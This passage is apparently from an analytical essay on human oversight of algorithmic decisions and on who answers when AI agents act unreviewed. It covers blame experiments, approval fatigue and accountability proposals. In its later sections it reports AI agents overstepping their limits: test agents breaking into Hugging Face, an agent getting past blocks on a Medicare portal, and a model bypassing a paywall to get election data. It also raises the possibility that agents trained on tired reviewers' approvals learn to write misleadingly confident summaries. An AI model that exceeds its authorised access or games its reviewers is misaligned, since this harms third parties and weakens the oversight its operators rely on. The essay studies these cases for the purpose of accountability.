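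Green's other objection, about accountability, is that governments feel able to use algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or abandon, because oversight seems to take care of the risks. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that mustn't change any.

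The agency and its supplier can then take credit for the algorithm and blame the staff for its mistakes. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who disciplined two of them and complained of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use a system known to perform badly on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

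Green doesn't want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would take place before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify in writing its decision to use one. Some uses would be banned, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, whether the agency could use an algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

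- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the combination beforehand, first on members of the public in a laboratory and then on its own staff, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Elected representatives or the public would then have to approve the plan. Green models this approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already use for new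 regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

Under this scheme, the benefits agency would have had to show beforehand that a reviewer could recognise a wrong match from a name and a percentage. It could not have shown this, and the problem would have come up while there was still time to redesign the reviewer's screen.

The weakest part of Green's argument is the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. He is right about the average, but results vary widely between tasks, and some judges beat the algorithm. He also mentions a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of a faulty tool's errors. His complaint that nobody had defined "meaningful" involvement is less true now that regulators such as the ICO have drafted criteria. But the objection about accountability would hold even if reviewers were competent. As Green points out, perfect reviewers would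 make it even harder to challenge an agency's decision to use an unjust system, because the agency could say that it had excellent safeguards.

His remedy has the same gap as an impact assessment. Voters could learn from a council vote who approved the program, which is more than most people know now, but the man who lost his flat still wouldn't know why his payments stopped. An agency could also use the council's approval to deflect blame, just as it uses a reviewer, especially if the councillors had only one evening to read 30 pages of technical documents.

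### "Human in the loop" as advertising

Companies can promise human oversight to sell a product as well as to comply with a law. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. A supplier that says it has a "human in the loop" makes its system sound safe without revealing what the person does.

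They think the phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem. In early robotics, sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a human operator could sit in that loop and change what happened. Keeping a colleague "in the loop", however, only means keeping her informed. A system that decides on loans or benefits usually has no comparable path for sending instructions back. Calling its reviewer a human in the loop can therefore suggest that she controls the system when she only receives information about it.

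Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the reviewer has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. Their paper is a short argument about language, and they haven't measured how common the practice is. Their test is designed for oversight meant to improve the quality of decisions, so an official who only explains decisions would fail it. If an organisation says she is there for accountability, the equivalent question is whether anyone has ever called on her to explain a decision, and what happened afterwards.

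### Whether the fault lies in the aim

Someone who defends human oversight as a way to keep someone accountable can accept nearly all of these criticisms. If people blamed Vasquez too much and Uber's managers too little, the obvious remedy is to assign the blame better. It doesn't follow that nobody should have to answer for Herzberg's death. The critics largely agree, and all of them want more accountability for people higher up. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, Elish and Hwang want to extend accountability to designers and engineers, and Green says that operators shouldn't be completely immune.

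The Boeing case supports this reply. People moved the blame from the pilots to the company because they insisted on finding out who was responsible, and the families would have been worse off if everyone had lost interest.

But this defends the aim of having someone answer, and a law or a company policy usually does something more specific by putting a person next to the machine. If that person predictably draws blame away from those in control, the rule works against its own aim. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. With nobody at the wheel to blame, attention went straight to the company. California suspended its permits, its chief executive resigned, and it later admitted giving regulators a false report. This isn't a clean comparison with Uber, because Cruise made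 things much worse for itself by trying to conceal part of what had happened, but it does show that accountability can reach a company without passing through an operator.

So the defenders are right that the aim survives, but they still have to show that a particular reviewer serves it. That depends partly on whether observers can tell a reviewer who had control from one who didn't.

### How observers divide the blame

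Experiments on car crashes give some reason for pessimism. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This is the pattern we would expect from a moral crumple zone, because a reviewer who approves a machine's error has also made one.

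In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility for a crash among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid, but still blamed the driver most. Telling a court that the reviewer had only 30 seconds may therefore help her less than we might hope.

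In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich collected data from 967 trial judges and found them biased against self-driving vehicles, assigning more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for the same accident. Together with the other experiments, this suggests that a company might reduce its own liability by keeping a person at the wheel, though none of the three studies tested that directly.

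The main worry for officials is that people will punish those who override an algorithm and excuse those who follow it. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), using two survey experiments on three representative American samples. Participants read about a judge who either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice and whose decision turned out badly. On the whole, agreeing with the algorithm didn't reduce blame and disagreeing didn't increase it. An algorithm's advice also made no more difference than advice from other sources. But people who generally trust elites blamed a judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm, while those who thought a judge had given up her responsibility by agreeing blamed her more for agreeing.

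This seems to conflict with Albright's suggestion that judges in Kentucky followed recommendations to avoid blame. Both could be right, since judges may fear a reaction that the public wouldn't have, or may care more about newspapers and colleagues than about the average voter.

Doctors seem to have better reason for such fears. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient had been harmed. When the system recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one got no similar protection.

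Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2025 study of radiologists in the journal *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. These are the percentages who thought that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
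| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so having an AI that made the same mistake didn't clearly help the radiologist, but disagreeing with an AI that was right clearly hurt. Some of this is reasonable, because the radiologist had dismissed a warning. But participants already knew the warning was correct, which a radiologist can't know when deciding. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to report everything the AI marks, including its false alarms.

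These cases were all imaginary, and most participants weren't judges or jurors in a real dispute. The scenarios also involved drivers, judges and doctors, who have more visible power than a clerk confirming matches, so people might sympathise more with the clerk. But they might never hear about the manager's rule, and then they wouldn't know whom to blame instead, even if they sympathised with her.

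### Warning signs

Observers often misjudge how much control a person had, so an inspector shouldn't rely on the agency's reputation or on who seems guilty. She can instead look for signs that a reviewer is there to take the blame. Most of these signs are in documents the agency already has.

- **Blame without power to refuse.** The inspector can take the last ten cases in which the agency disciplined a reviewer and check what the rules allowed at the time. If the reviewer would have needed a manager's permission to reject the result, the manager's name should be in the disciplinary file too.
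- **Targets that reward agreement.** UnitedHealth's alleged 1% target is an extreme example. A target for cases closed per hour can have the same effect if disagreeing takes longer than agreeing.
- **A clause that moves the responsibility.** The supplier's manual may require the reviewer to verify every result, while its sales brochure promises that the program will cut review time by 90%. Nobody can do both, and the supplier will quote the manual after an accident.
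- **Two descriptions of one system.** If the agency calls the program highly accurate when it asks for money and merely advisory when someone complains, it is doing what Green describes in Austria.
- **Investigations that end with the operator.** The inspector can read the agency's recent incident reports and count the recommendations. Retraining staff after every error, without ever changing a threshold or a screen, suggests that nobody has looked further up.
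- **Complaints that go no higher.** She can pick one complaint about a wrong match and follow it. If it never reached anyone who could change the matching rule, the agency has an accountability sink, however politely the reviewer replied.
- **Designers who never appear before the forum.** The witness lists from appeals, inquiries and council hearings show who has had to explain the system. If they contain only reviewers and their supervisors, the inspector should ask the tribunal to call whoever set the threshold and whoever at the supplier decided what the reviewer would see.

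## Assigning responsibility when AI agents act unreviewed

An inspector can look for those warning signs only where a person reviews the decisions. Many organisations now use AI agents, which are systems that receive a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and choose their own steps. If one of those steps harms somebody, there may be no named person who approved it. Requiring a person to approve every step would put a name on each one, but most of the approvals would involve no judgement.

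### Many steps and no single decision

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its matching program with an agent that investigates possible fraud. The agent searches employment data for the disabled man's name, picks his namesake, writes to the employer, files the reply, sends a warning letter and finally stops the payments. The agent made its mistake when it picked the namesake, but that step had no immediate effect on the man. By the last step, the file contains the employer's confirmation that someone of that name works there full-time. A reviewer who approved only that step would see evidence that looked stronger than a 97% match but was all about another man.

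Small error rates also add up. If an agent takes 20 steps per case and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right in only about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Many of the mistakes won't matter, but somebody has to look at the whole sequence to find out which ones do.

Some harms become visible only across many cases. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender's AI agent that proposes freezing risky accounts or sending them to debt collectors, while a person reviews about 300 proposals a day. The lender has no record of its customers' gender, but the agent guesses it from their names. In simulated data, the agent proposed these actions an average of 6 percentage points more often for customers it took for women than for equally risky customers it took for men. The researchers built this bias into the simulation, so the figure isn't evidence about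 real lenders. The reviewer would miss the bias because she could find nothing odd about any one frozen account.

They divide responsibility by stage. Whoever owns the model answers for its predictions, and whoever set the agent's objective answers for the grounds of its recommendations. The person who adopts a recommendation and whoever delegated the authority to do so both answer for that decision. The lender answers for carrying it out. When an agent does everything after the prediction, the lender answers for all those stages. In the example, they would fix the problem at the stage where the agent guessed the customer's gender, before anything reached the reviewer.

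### Why approval requests outrun attention

Making the agent ask permission before each step, the obvious alternative, would leave a reviewer little time for each request. If she has time for 45 cases a day at ten minutes each, and every case takes 20 steps, she would receive 900 requests a day and have 30 seconds for each.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who approve an agent's actions develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The reviewer is often also the agent's user, who has to monitor the agent while trying to finish her own work. To judge a request properly, she would need to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the material it used, but these accumulate faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced programmers assumed that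 an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

Human oversight can become less effective over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of the work. A caseworker who no longer investigates claims herself may lose the skill to recognise a bad investigation, and a new colleague may never learn it.

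Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could unintentionally produce agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries. A tribunal could then infer even less from an approval than it can now.

The paper argues a position and reviews other people's evidence, some of which is thin. It relies partly on programmers' own accounts of their boredom, and on early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence falls well short of showing that reviewing agents damages anyone's judgement. Two of the three authors work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the month before the paper appeared.

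One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose. The argument about volume is stronger because it relies on hardly any psychological assumptions, since even a fresh and skilled reviewer couldn't judge 900 requests a day.

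Their remedies include having the agent complete related actions and submit them together. The agency's reviewer might then notice the choice of namesake, because she would see it beside the actions that followed from it. They also want reviewers to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They don't want anyone who benefits from approving an agent's output to review that agent. They say an agency could also monitor whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

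### Who answered for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the breach, according to Townhall's *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, gave similar figures in an independent investigation published in August and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

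Nobody could have reviewed that traffic as it happened, and asking which of 700 agents made the decision is of little use. But people at OpenAI decided to run the test and chose which safeguards to switch off and how to keep the agents isolated, and somebody can explain those decisions. Loris Degioanni, who founded a cybersecurity company, similarly says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or access to a system.

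Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so the victim knew about the attack before the company responsible for it did. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published their own. The public therefore had a fairly full explanation within six weeks and didn't have to rely on OpenAI's version alone.

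Consequences are harder to find. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but the company imposed this on itself. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Reuters reported that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies. According to Axios, this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident didn't prompt it.

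### Who answered for the Medicare breach

The other incident was technically much smaller but drew more public questioning. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching healthcare spending during an internal test. It got past blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

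Documents released to the Australian parliament in November show how slowly news of the incident travelled. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

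Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the Medicare incident on 23 September. The week before, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* points out that the incident wasn't among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month.

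An Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI then called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI declined and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

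Committee members asked Kwon why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. He replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he admitted was "not good enough". He also said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

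The hearing comes close to what Bovens means by accountability, since the company had to explain itself to people who could argue back. But OpenAI chose who would speak for it, and the answers in these press reports explain the late email better than the breach itself. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had asked why a company would let agents use the internet with such "woeful oversight". Whoever approved the test conditions could probably answer that best.

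In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to "take accountability" partly by helping to develop practical ways to disclose such incidents. That may well be useful, but helping to design the rules is different from facing someone's judgement for what happened.

### What followed in Australia

A government taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that it hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences for the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

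A prosecution would have been difficult anyway. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intent or knowledge the offence requires, even though the agent may have done something they neither directed nor foresaw.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a suggested "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and it hadn't taken reasonable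 steps to stop the harm. A court would then need to examine the company's actions and could leave aside what an agent "knew".

None of this is law yet. The review told the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. For now, companies decide whether to disclose incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded to parliament (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). Parliament could question Kwon only because OpenAI had reviewed its old test records and sent an email.

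According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because a company that faces the same penalty whether or not it reports has a reason not to look through its records.

Governments can also withhold information. Australia hasn't published the review itself, and Albanese cited national security as the reason, so the public can't see how the reviewers judged the agencies' own delays. In the United States, Anthropic told Georgia's secretary of state that its model Claude had bypassed a paywall to get the state's vote counts. According to Townhall, Georgia disclosed this weeks later, nine days before the midterm elections and after Axios had asked about it.

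### A named owner or a responsible organisation

One proposal is to give every agent a named owner, who answers for how it is set up and supervised. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a philosophical argument for something similar. It argues that when an agent sends a harmful message, we should ask whether the agenda it was given protected what the person who delegated the work was required by her position to protect, such as confidential information, and whether she inspected and revised that agenda often enough for the risks. On this view, we shouldn't ask whether she foresaw or controlled the particular message, because she gave up that kind of control by delegating dozens of items an hour, so the answer would always be no.

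The paper calls this "strict moral answerability". It is plausible as a duty to explain, and it concerns decisions that a person actually made. If the benefits agency's agent had an owner, a tribunal could ask her why it could stop payments without first phoning the claimant. It would be unfair to blame her for every harm, because she may have set the agent up carefully and been unlucky. She also needs the power to restrict the agent or switch it off, because without it she would just be another scapegoat. And if she owns 50 agents, she may have no more time for each than the reviewer had for each request.

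Another proposal is to hold the organisation that deploys the agent responsible. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) draws on the law on people who act for others. An employer can be liable for supervising an employee badly, and its usual liability for an employee's mistakes can apply even if the employee departed from instructions. Courts need only find that the employer was able to control the employee, whether or not it did.

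This rule fits AI agents quite well, since an organisation couldn't escape responsibility by showing that it had told the agent to behave. But the legal relationship requires the agent's consent, which software can't give, so courts or legislators would have to extend the rule by analogy. In both 2026 incidents, OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them itself, so nobody had to decide whether the developer or the deployer was responsible. That question would arise if a benefits agency rented an agent from a supplier, and the man whose payments stopped shouldn't have to wait for the answer.

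### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

An outside evaluator can find things that a company hasn't looked for or would rather not mention. On the day Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the research lab Transluce said it had detected agents misbehaving as far back as March. Whiteman and colleagues report that the agents' unsuccessful attempts included one on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

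Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable people to do this and how anyone would know they were capable. Evaluators also need access to the right records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the controls a developer builds for itself don't provide accountability unless users, auditors and the people affected can connect them to authority, evidence and remedy. An excellent log doesn't help a claimant if neither she nor anyone acting for her can find out who authorised the action or get it reversed.

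In the United States, companies have voluntarily promised outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes.

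NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. If a company dismissed its auditor the next day, no court could use the accord to fine the company or make it take the auditor back. The company might lose customers or its standing with the government, which are consequences in Bovens's sense, but nobody is obliged to impose them. A company that lied about keeping its promise might also break ordinary laws against deception, but it would then answer for the lie and not for what its agents had done.

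An auditor under the accord could still ask better questions than an outsider, and its findings might persuade a board to stop a dangerous test. But an agreement between companies and a president gives neither Services Australia nor a private victim a right to an explanation.

### Approval for the few actions that matter

A company could also require human approval only for high-stakes actions, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to save attention for decisions that need it. If only two of the 20 steps in each benefits case can seriously hurt a claimant, the reviewer receives 90 requests a day and has five minutes for each. That may be enough time to check whether the employer's letter is about the right man, if she can see how the agent found the employer.

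But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes. In the Medicare incident, the agent's task was to research public spending, which few people would have called high-stakes. The company also has to make it technically impossible for the agent to take a restricted action without approval, because an agent that gets around a website's blocks might also get around a requirement to ask permission.

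These proposals supply different parts of accountability as Bovens defines it:

| Proposal | Someone obliged to explain | A forum that can question and judge | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Yes, for the agent's set-up and supervision | Her employer, and outsiders only if they can call her | Discipline or dismissal |
| Responsible organisation | Yes, through whomever it sends or a court calls | Courts, regulators and parliaments | Compensation or fines, where a law covers the harm |
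| Outside evaluator | Only if the company has to answer its questions | The evaluator itself, within its access | None, unless a regulator or board acts on its findings |
| White House accord | The company, to its own board and auditor | The auditor and the board committee | None in law |
| Approval of high-stakes actions | Yes, for the actions a person approved | None of its own | None of its own |

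Only a responsible organisation can offer an outsider all three parts, and only if a law covers the harm. The benefits agency would still need a named owner to explain how the agent was working, because a court can question an agency only by questioning someone in it.

### The reviewer and the principal in court

In their October 2026 book, Darapaneni and colleagues state that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal (the organisation that delegated work to it) and the person who reviews the agent. The claim appears to hold as of early December. The Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada had no reviewer to consider. In the nearest case, the Miami jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver who should have been watching the road. But the driver was a customer using his own car, and Tesla had built the system rather than delegated work to it.

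Neither 2026 incident could have tested the claim, because no reviewer had approved the agents' actions, which OpenAI learned about only afterwards. A test case is more likely to come from a company like the imaginary lender, where a person approves the agent's proposals. Darapaneni and colleagues think that the lender should answer for the frozen accounts and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. A court that agreed would still have to decide what to do about a reviewer who had noticed the pattern and kept approving.
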